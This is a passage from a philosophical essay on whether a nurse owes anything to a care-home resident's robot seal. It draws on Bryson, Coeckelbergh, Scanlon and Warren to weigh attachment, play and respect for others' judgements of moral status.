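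Bryson's second worry is that people who think of a military robot as making moral decisions may blame it for a death and overlook those who built it and sent it out. She compares this with blaming a few low-ranking soldiers for abuses that their commanders made possible. Institutions can escape responsibility even with simple machines. For example, if an early Sunday train fails to stop at an unstaffed, automated station, nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi.

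These worries lead Bryson to argue that people who build robots have a duty to make ones to which their owners have no ethical obligations. A robot's memories should be continuously backed up elsewhere, and its body should be easy to replace, so that nobody in a burning building would hesitate between saving a robot and saving a person. She holds that we have obligations *regarding* robots but not *to* them, and that a robot can be abused only in the way that a car, a piano or a couch can, through wasteful damage.

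The argument about resources has some force in Ruth's care home. If Tom spends half an hour cleaning the seal while another resident waits for help to get out of bed, he has his priorities wrong. But nothing in Ruth's case suggests that the seal takes her away from people. Bryson allows that emotional engagement with a robot may sometimes be good for both the person and society, and mentions evidence that isolated elderly people are healthier with companions such as dogs. She also says that nobody needs to stop people from naming or petting their robots. Her concern is that most people understand that robots are machines, and Ruth understands this.

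Bryson's argument also allows that imagining can create a moral patient. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson (2016) says that human cultures can make artefacts into moral patients, and that many have already done so with particular books and flags. She asks whether we *should* do the same with intelligent machines. Because people design both their ethical systems and their artefacts, she says, we can avoid the problem either by not giving machines this status or by not building machines that would merit it. She argues that a moral system should be coherent and should disturb existing norms as little as possible, and that both are reasons to avoid making intelligent machines moral patients. She describes this conclusion as still open to debate.

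DeGrazia would presumably disagree about the flag, since a flag has no interests. He could say that people protect it for the sake of those who honour it, which would make its standing indirect. But the concession wouldn't help Ruth much even if we took it literally. A society may give a flag its status through practices shared for generations, whereas Ruth is one person who plays with a seal, and nobody else in the home needs to have joined in.

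Sweeney and Bryson agree about what present robots are, but not about how to design them. Bryson wants designers to avoid human-like robots where they can, while Sweeney thinks this would lose much of what makes social robots useful. In practice, they disagree less than this suggests. Bryson helped to write the *Principles of Robotics* for a British research council, which say that designers should not use a robot's appearance to deceive and exploit vulnerable users. The group that wrote them knew that therapeutic robots are often meant to seem alive, and decided it was enough if the person responsible for buying a robot could find out how its "mind" works. In her 2016 paper, Bryson says that people should be able to feel for robots, as they do for fictional characters and plush toys, while knowing that robots are not moral subjects.

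### Does it matter that Tom can hit it?

Feelings about robots are not just like feelings about novels, because robots can be physically damaged. Sweeney raises this objection herself. When a villain stabs James Bond in the leg with a stiletto, nobody's leg is injured, but if Tom throws the seal at a wall, a real object breaks. Even a robot vacuum cleaner, which feels no stress, may overheat if somebody deliberately traps it in a corner.

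However, damage to an object is not the same as harm to a patient. Sweeney says that people often dislike seeing things destroyed, and may find it unpleasant to watch somebody smash the windows of a house even if they know it is due for demolition. Their discomfort doesn't make the house a victim. The seal is more upsetting because it might squeal and struggle when Tom hits it, but the squeal is part of what makes people imagine that the seal is in pain, and isn't evidence of whether it is.

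Sweeney then asks whether people's disgust at seeing robots destroyed could justify a ban. She notes that a liberal society permits many things that people find distasteful, such as talking with one's mouth full or having extreme tattoos. It restricts others, such as shouting, only in some circumstances, and always forbids a few, such as urinating in public. She thinks that when the law does intervene, it is probably because people can show a significant indirect harm, and she doubts that they could show one for the destruction of robots. Onlookers may be upset, but it would not be reasonable for their distress to last once they realise that their empathy is for a fiction.

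This argument works better for the law than for Tom. Mocking a frightened old woman is wrong even though it isn't illegal. Sweeney's claim about distress is about what would be reasonable, so people may remain upset even if she is right. She is also discussing onlookers with no special attachment to the robot. In a note, she sets aside robots that are someone's beloved property, and says it isn't clear whether "killing" one should count only as damage to property.

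She returned to such cases in *Could the destruction of a beloved robot be considered a hate crime?* (2023), arguing that a person's love for a robot partner is not a reason to give the robot rights, however devastating its loss would be. But she also argues that other people should recognise the loss as a bereavement, and that under certain conditions the law could treat destroying a beloved robot as a hate crime. So one can accept fictional dualism and still believe that others owe something to the person who loves the robot.

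The three-step argument is compatible with this too, because it rules out only duties to the seal itself. McLaughlin and Rose say that an owner who took apart a humanoid robot and sold the parts would do nothing wrong in itself, but that slapping one in front of a child would be wrong because of how it might affect the child. They don't think of the robot as a victim in either case. Similarly, Tom might have to treat the seal gently because of what he owes Ruth.

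Someone who thinks imagined status binds nobody else could accept this and argue that if Tom has to be careful with the seal, it is because Ruth is attached to it, not because of what she imagines. Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023) makes the related point that owners may well be dismayed when somebody damages their robot, but so may the owners of cars and bicycles. If Ruth loved an old cardigan as much as she loves the seal, Tom would have the same kind of reason not to throw it out, although she doesn't imagine that the cardigan is anyone.

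This is right about the source of the duty, since Tom would owe it to Ruth in both cases. But what she imagines can affect what he has to do. She wouldn't mind if he left her cardigan in a cold room overnight, but she would mind if he left the seal there, because in her game the seal would be cold.

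## The view that we owe it to the person who cares

If Ruth's love for the seal means that Tom may not throw it out, her feelings have put him under a duty. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, has tried to work out when this can happen. Much of his earlier work describes how people come to see a robot as more than a machine, for instance through the way they talk to it. In a 2021 paper about "Teddy Bear 2.0", a toy bear with the intelligence and autonomy of a social robot, he says this work left a gap, because we might understand exactly how someone came to call her robot "he" and care about it, and still not know whether anybody owes the robot anything.

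Coeckelbergh's answer relies on indirect standing. He can't see how robots could have direct standing, but he leaves the question open because his arguments don't depend on it. They assume only that the people who deal with robots matter morally. He proposes that we give a robot moral standing if it meets at least one of four conditions:

1. *Character.* Other people would think that anyone who did something bad to the robot was a bad person, or a danger to humans.
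2. *Attachment.* A user has a relationship with the robot, even if only on her side, and has developed feelings of attachment and empathy towards it.
3. *Play or joint work.* The robot takes part in an activity with a human, and it is desirable or necessary that the activity continues.
4. *Doubt.* A user seriously doubts whether the robot is a mere thing.

Each condition is sufficient but not necessary. The character condition comes from Kant's remarks about a man who has his dog shot, and it concerns what sort of person Tom would be. The attachment and play conditions are more relevant to Ruth, because under them her relation to the seal gives Tom a reason to act.

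Coeckelbergh thinks a robot's indirect standing depends on how fully it meets the conditions, and is probably lower than direct standing would be. In *Why Care About Robots?* (2018), he had already called this kind of standing "weak" and complained that the arguments for it are about humans, regardless of what happens to the robot. His complaint is reasonable if we want to know what the seal is, but it matters much less if we want to know what Tom owes Ruth.

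### The argument from attachment

Coeckelbergh gives the example of a care robot that comforts a patient. Someone might decide not to hit the robot because he respects the patient's feelings, even if he thinks the robot has no standing at all. The patient could also ask him not to hit it, and give her feelings as the reason. For Ruth, the argument goes like this:

1. Ruth is a moral patient, so Tom has a reason not to hurt or disregard her.
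2. Ruth cares about the seal.
3. If Tom harmed the seal, he would hurt or disregard Ruth.
4. So Tom has a reason not to harm the seal.

Tom can accept all of this and still think the seal is an appliance. Ruth's imagining matters because it is a large part of why she cares. The conclusion is modest, since other reasons can outweigh this one. If the building were on fire, for example, Tom should carry out a resident rather than the seal.

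"Hurt or disregard" in the third step covers two different things. The simplest explanation of Tom's reason is that Ruth would be in pain. T. M. Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, says that we must avoid harming others and must relieve their pain and distress at least when we can do so without great sacrifice. Tom would sacrifice almost nothing by leaving the seal alone.

But distress doesn't always create a duty. Suppose another resident gets upset whenever a nurse of a different race touches his cup. He may suffer more than Ruth would, but the nurse still has no duty to keep away from the cup. *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989) discusses a similar objection by John Rawls, who thought that the pleasure people take in discriminating against others should not count equally with other satisfactions when we work out what is just. The resident's distress seems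 to deserve the same treatment. Ruth's distress is different because her love for a robot seal demeans nobody.

Another explanation is that Tom should respect Ruth's autonomy. Her mind is clear, and it is up to her how she spends her mornings. If Tom took the seal away because he thought a jigsaw would do her more good, he would wrong her even if he was right and she soon cheered up. However, autonomy gives her a say only over her own life, and people care about many things outside their own lives. Coeckelbergh describes engineers at Boston Dynamics kicking a robot dog called Spot to show that it could keep its balance. People who saw this wrote "Poor Spot!" and told the company to stop. They may have been sincerely upset, but the engineers hadn't interfered with how any of them lived.

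Tom's reason might instead come from the worth of what Ruth values. In the University of Washington's *Social robots deserve our appreciation, bioethicist says*, Nancy Jecker suggests that relationships with social robots might be highly valued, and that this may itself justify treating the robots with respect. Tom would then protect the seal for the same sort of reason he would avoid wrecking a friendship. But he may think a friendship with a robot isn't worth much. If people owed Ruth something only when they shared her opinion of the friendship, she would have no protection from those most likely to throw the seal out.

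Scanlon's Venice example shows how Tom's reason differs from Ruth's. Scanlon imagines that he is working to save Venice, and that a wealthy benefactor saves it "for me". He finds this odd, because the reasons to save Venice have nothing to do with him. It would not be odd for Tom to look after the seal for Ruth, since he sees no other reason to do so. Ruth moves the seal away from a draught because he is cold in her game, not for the sake of her own comfort. When Tom does the same, he is helping with something she cares about, and he doesn't need to admire it. Her pain and her autonomy give him enough reason.

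### Changing the case

**Ruth never finds out.** Suppose Tom kicks the seal every night in the storeroom and never leaves a mark. Ruth's experience doesn't change, so her pain can't explain why he should stop. But some things may be bad for a person even if they don't affect her experience. Scanlon describes a man who is happy only because he doesn't know that his seemingly devoted friends are deceiving him, and thinks this man's life is worse for him than a similar life with true friends. Scanlon also imagines admiring a stranger and wanting her to succeed in her struggles. He thinks her failure wouldn't make his own life worse if he had no other connection with her.

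Ruth is much closer to the seal than he is to the stranger, because looking after it is part of how she lives. She isn't deceived about the seal, as the man is about his friends, because she already knows it can't feel a kick. But she may be deceived about Tom. If he asks after the seal every morning and she takes him for an ally, he is a false friend to her. It may also be true in her game that somebody kicked the seal in the night, just as there can be a bear in a thicket where no child has looked. She would presumably rather this weren't true, which gives Tom some reason to stop, though not a strong one. A better reason in practice is that he can seldom be sure she won't find out.

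Suppose Tom breaks the seal and leaves an identical one on Ruth's chair. She doesn't notice, and the new one comforts her just as well. If only her comfort mattered, he would have put everything right. But many people would feel that he had taken something from her, as they would if a jeweller secretly swapped a widow's wedding ring for a perfect copy.

Whether Ruth has lost anything she loved depends on what she loved. She may love this particular object, including the patches where her hands have worn down the fur. Or she may love the character, who could survive a change of robot, just as Hamlet survives a change of actor. In that case she could carry on with the new seal and say that he had been in hospital. It is her game, so she should decide whether the new seal is him. If Tom hides what he has done, he takes that decision away from her. Respect for her autonomy can explain why this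 is wrong even though she feels no pain. But if Tom had killed her cat and brought her its twin, he would have wronged the first cat even if she accepted the twin.

The argument works just as well if Ruth loves a teddy bear or a car. Coeckelbergh accepts this, but he thinks a social robot is likely to meet his conditions more fully because it invites more attachment and empathy. So the robot's abilities matter here only because of the feelings they produce in people.

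A man who polishes his old car every Sunday may be attached to it without feeling any empathy for it. Coeckelbergh's condition includes both feelings, but the four-step argument requires only that the man cares about the car. The argument is therefore not specific to robots. Someone could object to this, but it seems to me to count in the argument's favour, or at least not against it, because Tom would not have to accept anything new. Most of us already think we should be careful with things that other people love.

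Coeckelbergh also suggests a much wider version of the condition, in which we could give an entity standing if we can *imagine* having a relationship with it, even if it is far away or doesn't exist yet. But Tom can imagine somebody growing fond of a seal that is still boxed in the warehouse, or of a kettle. Until somebody does, he wouldn't hurt or disregard anyone by breaking either one. The wider version would also give standing to nearly every object, even if nobody like Ruth cared about it.

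Suppose Ruth's attachment to the seal harms her: she stops going to meals because she won't leave the seal by itself. Coeckelbergh's argument about play assumes that the activity is good, but he doesn't require the attachment to be good. As he states the condition, the seal keeps its standing however badly the attachment affects her.

Tom's concern for Ruth's well-being now conflicts with his respect for her choices. Scanlon discusses someone who has good reason to become an artist or a labour organiser even though it may make his life go worse, and thinks that friends and family may have reason to help him anyway, depending on their relationship to him. As a nurse, Tom has a particular responsibility to see that residents eat, so he can't just leave the choice to Ruth. He could bring meals to her room, or suggest that she bring the seal to the dining room. He would have more reason to overrule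 her if she weren't thinking clearly. But even if her attachment is harmful, it wouldn't be all right for him to break the seal, since that would add grief to her other troubles.

### Attachment without ownership

The manager's permission to throw the seal away releases Tom from any duty to respect the home's property, but not from what he owes Ruth.

The two duties also end in different ways. Tom may not smash a vase his neighbour has forgotten she owns, because it is still hers. But if Ruth stopped caring about the seal, her attachment would no longer give him a reason to protect it. The duties call for different compensation too. An owner usually has little to complain about if she gets an identical replacement, whereas Ruth may feel she has lost something irreplaceable.

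A duty based on attachment can bind the owner too. If Ruth's love for the seal gives Tom a reason not to throw it out, it gives the manager the same reason. This may seem to let people gain a say over other people's belongings just by growing fond of them. Suppose you want to cut down a tree in your garden, and your neighbour has loved looking at it for years. It would be decent to warn her, and perhaps to listen if she asked you to keep it, but most people would say you may cut it down.

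Ruth has a stronger claim than the neighbour if the home gave her the seal hoping she would take to it. Jecker makes a similar point in the University of Washington article. She says that people design social robots so that humans can bond with them, and should be similarly thoughtful about how they treat the robots. A home that has encouraged Ruth's attachment can't fairly dismiss it as a whim when the seal becomes inconvenient.

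### Play and joint work

Coeckelbergh illustrates the play condition with a child who enjoys playing with a dog and a blind person who needs a guide dog. Apart from any other reasons not to harm these dogs, harming them would spoil the child's game or leave the blind person without a guide. Similarly, people may play with a robot, work alongside it or need its help in old age. If the activity is good, he says, it would be wrong to harm the robot because of the consequences for the humans.

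This condition protects some people who aren't attached to a robot. Suppose Elsie, the other resident who plays with the seal, enjoys it at a group session every Tuesday but wouldn't mind if the staff scrapped it on Wednesday and replaced it by the following week. Tom still has a reason not to take it away during the session, just as he would have a reason not to burst a football while children were playing with it. But her play gives him no reason to avoid replacing the seal with an identical one, or to stop kicking it at night if it works perfectly in the morning.

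The play condition gives Tom a reason not to spoil the game, but it doesn't require him to join in. It also doesn't settle what he should do when two games conflict. Elsie's grandson might want to pretend the seal is a sea monster and hunt it with a walking stick, while Ruth wants nobody to hurt it. Both are playing, so Tom has to compare what each would lose. The boy could hunt a cushion instead, but Ruth may not be able to replace the seal.

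### How strong is Ruth's claim?

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, gives a reason to doubt that Tom owes Ruth more if she cares more about the seal. Coeckelbergh's view seems to imply something like that claim, since he thinks a robot's standing depends on how fully it meets the conditions.

Almost any theory of right and wrong needs a standard for comparing how actions affect different people. Scanlon calls a standard subjective if it uses only the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He argues that subjective standards often give the wrong answer about how urgent a claim is. In an example that Cohen quotes, a man would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. He may care more about the monument than about food, but strangers have a stronger reason to help him eat than to help him build it, even if both would require the same sacrifice from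 them. Scanlon allows that the man may have *some* claim to help with the monument.

Cohen is more sympathetic to the man. He thinks everyone should be equally able to worship, so he sees nothing very odd in a believer asking for a public subsidy because his form of worship happens to be expensive. Scanlon thinks that someone's claim to help is equally strong whether she chose an activity or drifted into it by chance, but Cohen would favour a person who acquired an expensive interest by accident over one who developed it deliberately, knowing the cost. On Cohen's view, Ruth has a stronger case if she never went looking for a robot and somebody simply gave her one.

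Scanlon himself says the reasons for using an objective standard seem inconclusive and possibly circular. But we can accept his verdict about the monument without a complete theory of which interests are urgent.

The monument example is about aid, and people can often object to interference even when they have no claim to aid. I may have no duty to help the man build his monument, but that doesn't mean I may knock it down. So the example does little to weaken the demand that Tom not damage the seal in Ruth's sight. She has an urgent interest in avoiding that distress, and he can respect it with almost no effort. The example does even less to weaken the demand that he not ridicule her. It is humiliating to be laughed at by one's nurse, whether about a robot, a prayer or a wig, and Ruth can object to that even if she doesn't love the seal very much.

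Her attachment gives weaker support to the demand that Tom never damage the seal, even in secret. A weak reason may be enough when he has nothing to gain by damaging it, but it wouldn't be enough if the seal carried an infection and the staff had to destroy it to protect the other residents.

If Ruth wants Tom to call the seal "he" and ask how he slept, she is asking for help with her game. It might be kind of him to agree, but her wanting it doesn't make it his duty. She can play without him, and he may be uncomfortable pretending. He could say "your seal", which neither mocks her nor commits him to playing.

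Scanlon's example matters most when accommodating Ruth's attachment would burden other people. Suppose the seal breaks down beyond repair and the home would have to buy a new Paro. Ruth would willingly give up her dinners to have one. The home should ask what the seal does for her, rather than conclude that it is as urgent as dinner. If it relieves her loneliness, she has a serious claim to something that will do that, but a much cheaper robot cat might do it too. If she insists on a seal only because she loves seals, the strength of her preference doesn't oblige the home to pay the difference.

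Finally, her attachment can't support the demand that Tom accept the seal as a moral patient, because it isn't evidence that anyone can wrong the seal.

### When the user is in doubt

Coeckelbergh's doubt condition applies to people who live or deal with a robot and begin to wonder whether it is only a thing. He points out that people have made serious mistakes about the moral standing of other humans and of animals. He thinks that when we are in doubt, we should give the robot some standing, because the consequences of being wrong would be too serious. In one of his examples, you are dealing with an agent over the internet and really can't tell whether it is a human or a machine, so you shouldn't press a button that would destroy it.

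He counts this as an argument for indirect standing because it starts from a human's doubt. But you would hold back from pressing the button because there might be someone there to wrong, so you would be taking precautions in case the agent had *direct* standing. In the attachment case, Tom is protecting the seal for Ruth's sake, and he doesn't have to think he might wrong the seal itself.

Ruth, as described, has no such doubt. She can imagine the seal shivering and still be certain that the machine feels nothing, just as a reader can dread what will happen to Anna Karenina without suspecting that Anna exists.

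After two years of talking to the seal every morning, she might start to wonder whether it understood her. Coeckelbergh thinks that this kind of doubt in one user is enough to give a robot some standing, though other people can always challenge it. If Tom had looked at the wiring and had no doubt, he would have to decide how much weight to give hers.

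## The view that we should respect one another's judgements of moral status

In *Moral Status* (1997), the American philosopher Mary Anne Warren argued that when people disagree about what has moral status, they should respect one another's judgements, up to a point. This is the last of her seven principles, and how far it applies depends on the other six.

### Warren's seven principles

Warren opposed theories that make moral status depend on a single criterion. Each of the usual criteria seems wrong in some cases. If only life counted, a bacterium would have the same status as a squirrel. If only moral agency counted, a newborn baby would have no moral status, and if only relationships counted, nobody would owe anything to a stray dog that had never met a human.

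Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on "Full" Moral Status*, explains that Warren relied on reflective equilibrium. In this method, we start with the moral judgements about particular cases that seem clearest and look for general principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise one or the other. Warren concluded that moral status depends on several criteria and comes in degrees, so a mouse has some but a normal adult human has more.

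Three of her principles concern intrinsic properties and four concern relations. A blogger on global ethics sets them out in *Warren's Multi-criterial theory of moral status*:

1. *Respect for Life.* Nobody should kill or harm a living thing without a good reason.
2. *Anti-Cruelty.* Nobody should kill sentient beings or make them suffer, unless there is no other feasible way to achieve something important to humans or to others with more than a merely sentient being's status.
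3. *Agent's Rights.* All moral agents have full and equal basic rights, including life and liberty.
4. *Human Rights.* Humans who can feel but are not moral agents, such as babies, have the same rights, within the limits of their capacities.
5. *Ecological.* Living things that are important to their ecosystems have a stronger status than their intrinsic properties would give them, and people may extend this to species and habitats.
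6. *Interspecific.* Non-human members of mixed social communities, such as pets, also have a stronger status than their intrinsic properties would give them.
7. *Transitivity of Respect.* As far as they can in practice, and without doing wrong, "moral agents should respect one another's attributions of moral status".

From the fourth principle onwards, each applies only within the limits of the ones before it, so the seventh gives way to all the others. If someone judges that another race has a lower status, nobody has to respect that judgement, because the third and fourth principles give everyone the same rights. But the seventh can still limit what people do under the first, because Warren says a good reason for killing a living thing must not violate any of the later principles. Suppose a village holds an old tree sacred, and a newcomer wants to cut it down to improve his view. He has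 to take the villagers' judgement into account, even though the tree's own claim on him is slight.

The first five principles don't protect Ruth's seal, because it isn't alive, can't feel, isn't a moral agent or a human, and has no part in an ecosystem. If Warren's theory protects it at all, it must do so through the sixth or seventh.

Nobody seems to have applied the seventh principle to robot pets, so using it for Ruth and Tom extends Warren's theory to a new case. *Rights for Robots* lists her among the philosophers with general theories of moral status, and adds that few of them have drawn the boundaries with robots in mind. The closest work may be Scheessele's (2018) *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*, which ranks an entity by whether it has moral agency, sentience or merely "a good of its own", as an oak tree does. He thinks some machines have about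 as much moral status as plants. But his criteria are all properties of the machine, so Ruth's opinion of the seal would not affect its moral status.

### What counts as respect

Tom could respect Ruth's judgement by listening to her reasons, by changing how he behaves, or by coming to agree with her. Warren clearly requires him to listen, since she says we must give "a fair hearing" to other people's reasons. She doesn't require him to agree unless he has good reason to. He may reject judgements that are irrational, cruel, disrespectful of life, incompatible with anyone's rights, or bad for social or biological communities.

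It is less clear whether respecting someone's judgement also requires us to change our behaviour. Suppose a man listens attentively while a Buddhist explains why a statue is holy, thanks him, and then hangs his hat on it. Most of us wouldn't say that he had respected the Buddhist's judgement, even though he listened to the reasons for it. Warren defends her principle by saying that it is hard to respect people without respecting, "to some degree", whatever they hold in high regard. So she must think that respect sometimes affects what we do, though she leaves open how much.

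The principle's name suggests a stricter claim than Warren is committed to, since she includes the phrase "to some degree" and lists judgements that we may reject. In logic, a relation such as "taller than" is transitive because, whenever A has it to B and B has it to C, A also has it to C. If respect were transitive, and Tom respected Ruth while Ruth respected the seal, Tom would have to respect the seal. If Ruth also respected Elsie, and Elsie revered a teapot, he would have to respect the teapot too. But people can respect a colleague who admires a fraud without respecting the fraud.

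Respecting a judgement differs from sparing someone's feelings. Suppose a visiting chaplain tells Tom that nobody should hit a machine that looks like an animal. The chaplain has no attachment to the seal and wouldn't be upset if Tom hit it. A duty based on attachment gives Tom no reason to consider the chaplain's judgement, but Warren's principle does. The principle would also apply to Ruth's judgement if she were too stoical to be upset, or if Tom hit the seal only at night and she never found out.

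Tom could also spare Ruth's feelings without respecting her judgement. If he talked to her as he would to a toddler and agreed with everything she said about the seal, she might be happy. He would show her more respect by telling her he disagreed and asking why she saw it as she did.

Even so, the principle seems to give the seal only indirect standing. The blogger argues that stone statues can become moral patients because people value them, but also says that we respect such statues for the sake of something else. If a moral patient is something that people can wrong, a statue doesn't become one just by being valued.

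Lovering points out a related problem in Warren's theory. She defines moral status so that if something has it, that thing's needs must matter in their own right, not merely because meeting them benefits other people. But she also thinks we might be wise to give moral status to plant and animal species because this would help humanity survive. Lovering objects that her definition rules out giving it for that reason. He doesn't discuss the seventh principle, but it has much the same problem, since the seal's need for a warm room doesn't start to matter in its own right just because Ruth judges that it does. The simplest solution is to treat the seventh principle as a duty to the people who make the judgements.

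### Statues, bodies, flags and robot dogs

In 2001 the Taliban dynamited two giant statues of the Buddha, carved into the cliffs at Bamiyan in Afghanistan in about the sixth century. The statues couldn't feel anything, but people around the world thought it was wrong to destroy them. The blogger uses this case to show why Warren's seventh principle is attractive.

The case also shows what a fair hearing might involve. A Taliban envoy said that foreigners had offered money to restore the statues but refused to spend it on feeding children. The blogger agrees that hungry children matter more than statues, but replies that nobody had to blow up the statues to feed the children. The blogger takes the envoy's reason seriously and finds that it doesn't support what the Taliban did.

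However, the Taliban also judged the statues to be idols, and the blogger thinks Warren has no satisfactory way of deciding between that judgement and the Buddhists'. One of the blogger's suggestions is to count the people on each side, but then a dozen staff who saw the seal as an appliance could outvote Ruth. The blogger's other suggestion, that the Taliban could have covered the statues, would work better in a care home. The seal could stay in Ruth's room, where most of the staff would seldom have to deal with it.

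Human remains raise a similar problem. The Greek historian Herodotus tells how Darius, the king of Persia, asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. They said nothing would persuade them. He then asked some Callatians, an Indian people who did eat their dead, what he would have to pay them to burn the bodies, as the Greeks did, and they begged him not to speak of such a thing. A Greek could respect the Callatians' judgement by leaving their dead alone, without copying their funerals. But unlike the seal, a body was once a person, who may have had wishes about what would happen to it.

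Like the seal, a flag was never anyone, but a soldier who folds one carefully needn't think that he could wrong the cloth. He may be honouring what it stands for, such as his country or the people who died for it, and may take someone burning it in front of him as an insult to them. Tom could similarly insult Ruth by dropping the seal in a bin while looking her in the eye. This would be wrong even if neither of them thought the seal had any moral status, so respect for flags gives only limited support to a principle about judgements of moral status.

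The closest comparison comes from Japan, where Kofukuji, a Buddhist temple in Chiba Prefecture, near Tokyo, has held services for hundreds of broken Aibo robot dogs since 2015. Sony stopped making the original Aibo in 2006 and stopped repairing it in 2014. A repair company called A-Fun sends the dogs to the temple, and its engineers use them for spare parts after the service. Japanese temples and shrines have held services for dolls and worn-out sewing needles for much longer.

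An engineer who thinks the robot dogs are only machines can respect such a service by keeping quiet during the chanting, and nobody expects him to leave the dogs intact afterwards. How to respect someone's judgement about a robot depends on what that person thinks the robot is owed, so it doesn't always mean protecting the robot from damage.

The people at the temple share a practice that belongs to a long tradition. Because the practice is shared, a visitor can find out what would be disrespectful without asking each owner, and the tradition is some evidence that people are serious. Ruth has neither a shared practice nor a tradition, but she can tell Tom what she minds, and he has some evidence that she is serious because he knows she has talked to the seal every morning for two years.

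Ruth may find it harder to give Tom reasons. In the University of Washington article, Nancy Jecker offers one kind of reason when she compares respect for robots to the reverence that the Sherpa people of Nepal feel for the Himalayas. She accepts that robots have no quality that compels respect, but suggests that if we opened ourselves to them as we do to a majestic mountain, we might behave better in our relationships with them. Tom can consider this argument without believing anything false about motors and sensors, but Ruth may never have thought of anything like it.

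### Imagining and judging

Warren's principle is about attributions of moral status, and it isn't obvious that Ruth has made one. She imagines that the seal feels the cold, but if Tom asked her whether people could wrong it, she might well say no.

Many owners of robot pets seem to be in the same position. *Hardware companions?* (2003) analysed 6,438 postings on forums for Aibo owners, and reports figures of 60% for talk of the dog's mental states and 59% for talk of social rapport with it. But the owners seldom said that Aibo had moral standing, such as having rights or deserving respect. If the principle covers only sincere judgements of moral status, most of these owners made no judgement for others to respect.

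On that reading, the principle also seems to favour people who are confused. A resident who sincerely believes that her seal suffers has made a judgement, so Tom must give her a fair hearing. The principle doesn't require him to do the same for Ruth, who understands the machine and so has made no such judgement. But the first resident may gain little, because once Tom has heard her out, he can reject her judgement if it rests on a mistake about what the robot can feel.

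We could read "attribution" more broadly, so that treating something as having moral status counts as attributing it. Ruth would then qualify, but so would a child who tucks a doll into bed, and the child isn't offering anyone a reason to think that the doll matters. Warren's fair hearing is for reasons, and it is hard to see how Tom could give a game that kind of hearing.

Ruth does make some sincere judgements about the game, though. She may think playing it is a good way to spend her mornings, and that people shouldn't treat the seal roughly while it is part of her life. Tom can ask her to explain these judgements and take her answers seriously. But the judgements are about what is valuable in Ruth's life and how people should behave around her. Warren's reason for her principle, that it is hard to respect people while disregarding what they hold dear, still applies to some extent, but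 the result is close to the view that Tom owes something to Ruth because she cares.

The principle applies most clearly to someone who knows that the robot feels nothing and still sincerely judges that people should respect it, as Jecker does. If Ruth came to hold a view like that, Tom couldn't dismiss it as a mistake about how the robot works or treat it as play.

### Must Ruth respect Tom's judgement too?

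Suppose Ruth does come to think that the seal matters morally, while Tom still thinks it is a thing. Warren says that we should listen to people who give something a *weaker* status than we would, as well as those who give it a stronger one. So if Tom should respect Ruth's judgement, Ruth should presumably respect his. If respecting a judgement meant letting the other person act on it in every way, they could not both do it, because Tom could throw the seal across the room and Ruth could forbid him to.

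The view raises no difficulty if respect means only a fair hearing. Ruth owes Tom as much attention as he owes her, and she shouldn't call him heartless just because he sees the robot as motors and fur.

If the seal is a mere thing, Tom *may* throw it, but he doesn't have to. He can put it down gently every day without going against his judgement, just as someone who eats meat can share a vegetarian dinner without giving up any principles. But Ruth couldn't throw the seal without going against her judgement. So if they both handle it gently, neither has to do anything they think is wrong.

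This works because Tom's judgement is permissive. The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* quotes a similar judgement from the animal-rights organisation PETA: "it really doesn't matter what you do to a tin object." Someone who thinks this loses almost nothing by leaving the object alone.

But Tom might think that treating robots as moral patients does harm. In the same article, the psychologist Peter Kahn worries about children whose robotic pets replace real animals. He thinks that a real animal's needs teach children something about the limits of their own desires, and that relationships with robots will be only "partially moral". In *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle*, Kaczmarek (2026) rejects the common assumption that it is safer to include too many things in the moral community than too few. She argues that, with AI, the risks of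 attributing too much moral status are more likely in the short term.

If Tom agreed with Kaczmarek, he could still put the seal down gently, since this doesn't commit him to any view about its moral status. But if Ruth asked him to say that the seal could be wronged, he would have to express a judgement he thinks is false and possibly harmful. Ruth could hardly demand this in the name of respecting people's judgements.

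Other residents may have opinions about the seal too. *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?* (Donath, 2018) describes an advertisement in which a boy sits beside a lake with a shiny metal robot dog. Some people found the advertisement "heartwarming", while others were horrified by what they saw as a "weapon-like creature". If another resident felt the same horror at the seal, Ruth couldn't expect him to sit beside it at lunch. She could keep it on her side of the room, and he could leave it alone when he walked past.

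How we understand the disagreement also depends on what moral status is. On the realist view that Torrance discusses, at least one of Ruth and Tom is wrong about the seal, and listening to each other might help them find out who. If people create moral status through their social practices, there may be no fact about the seal for them to discover, and a fair hearing would be more like a negotiation. Warren's principle could be useful in either case, because Ruth and Tom have to get along while they disagree.

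### Could any whim bind other people?

The principle that we should respect one another's judgements of moral status would be absurd if it required us to honour every such judgement. A man could announce on Monday that his stapler is sacred and on Tuesday that his mug is, and his colleagues would have to honour both claims.

Warren has some protection against this. His colleagues have to listen to his reasons, but if he has none, they have little to consider. The principle also applies only where respect is feasible. A care home can work around one robot seal, but the staff couldn't do their jobs if each of forty residents declared a different piece of furniture untouchable.

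She also allows people to reject irrational judgements, but it is hard to say which ones are irrational. Suppose Tom counts a judgement as irrational whenever it depends on a belief that he thinks is false. If he is an atheist, he could dismiss every religious reason for revering an object, and the principle would protect very little that he didn't already accept. If he instead counts only self-contradictory judgements as irrational, he can't reject the judgement of the man with the stapler on this ground, as long as the man is consistent.

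A better test might be how serious the person is. We can ask how long they have held the judgement, how much it matters in the rest of their life, and whether they would give anything up for it. The man with the stapler would probably fail. Ruth might pass, but only if she had made a judgement about the seal at all. Even then, Tom would need a stronger case from her to do something expensive than to handle the seal with care.

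A judgement shouldn't also need a tradition behind it to deserve respect. The first service for robot dogs had no tradition behind it, and every older custom was once new. The blogger expects societies to work out which judgements deserve respect by asking people to justify them and examining their answers. Some judgements eventually become conventions, as happened with private property. Until then, Ruth has to rely on explaining herself to the people around her.

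### Could a robot join a mixed community?

Warren's sixth principle could help Ruth without requiring her to judge that the seal has moral status. It gives extra status to non-human members of mixed social communities. Warren supports it by citing the British philosopher Mary Midgley, who observed that human communities have always included animals. These animals have different roles, and people owe them different things. A family may treat its dog almost as a relative while expecting its ox to pull a plough.

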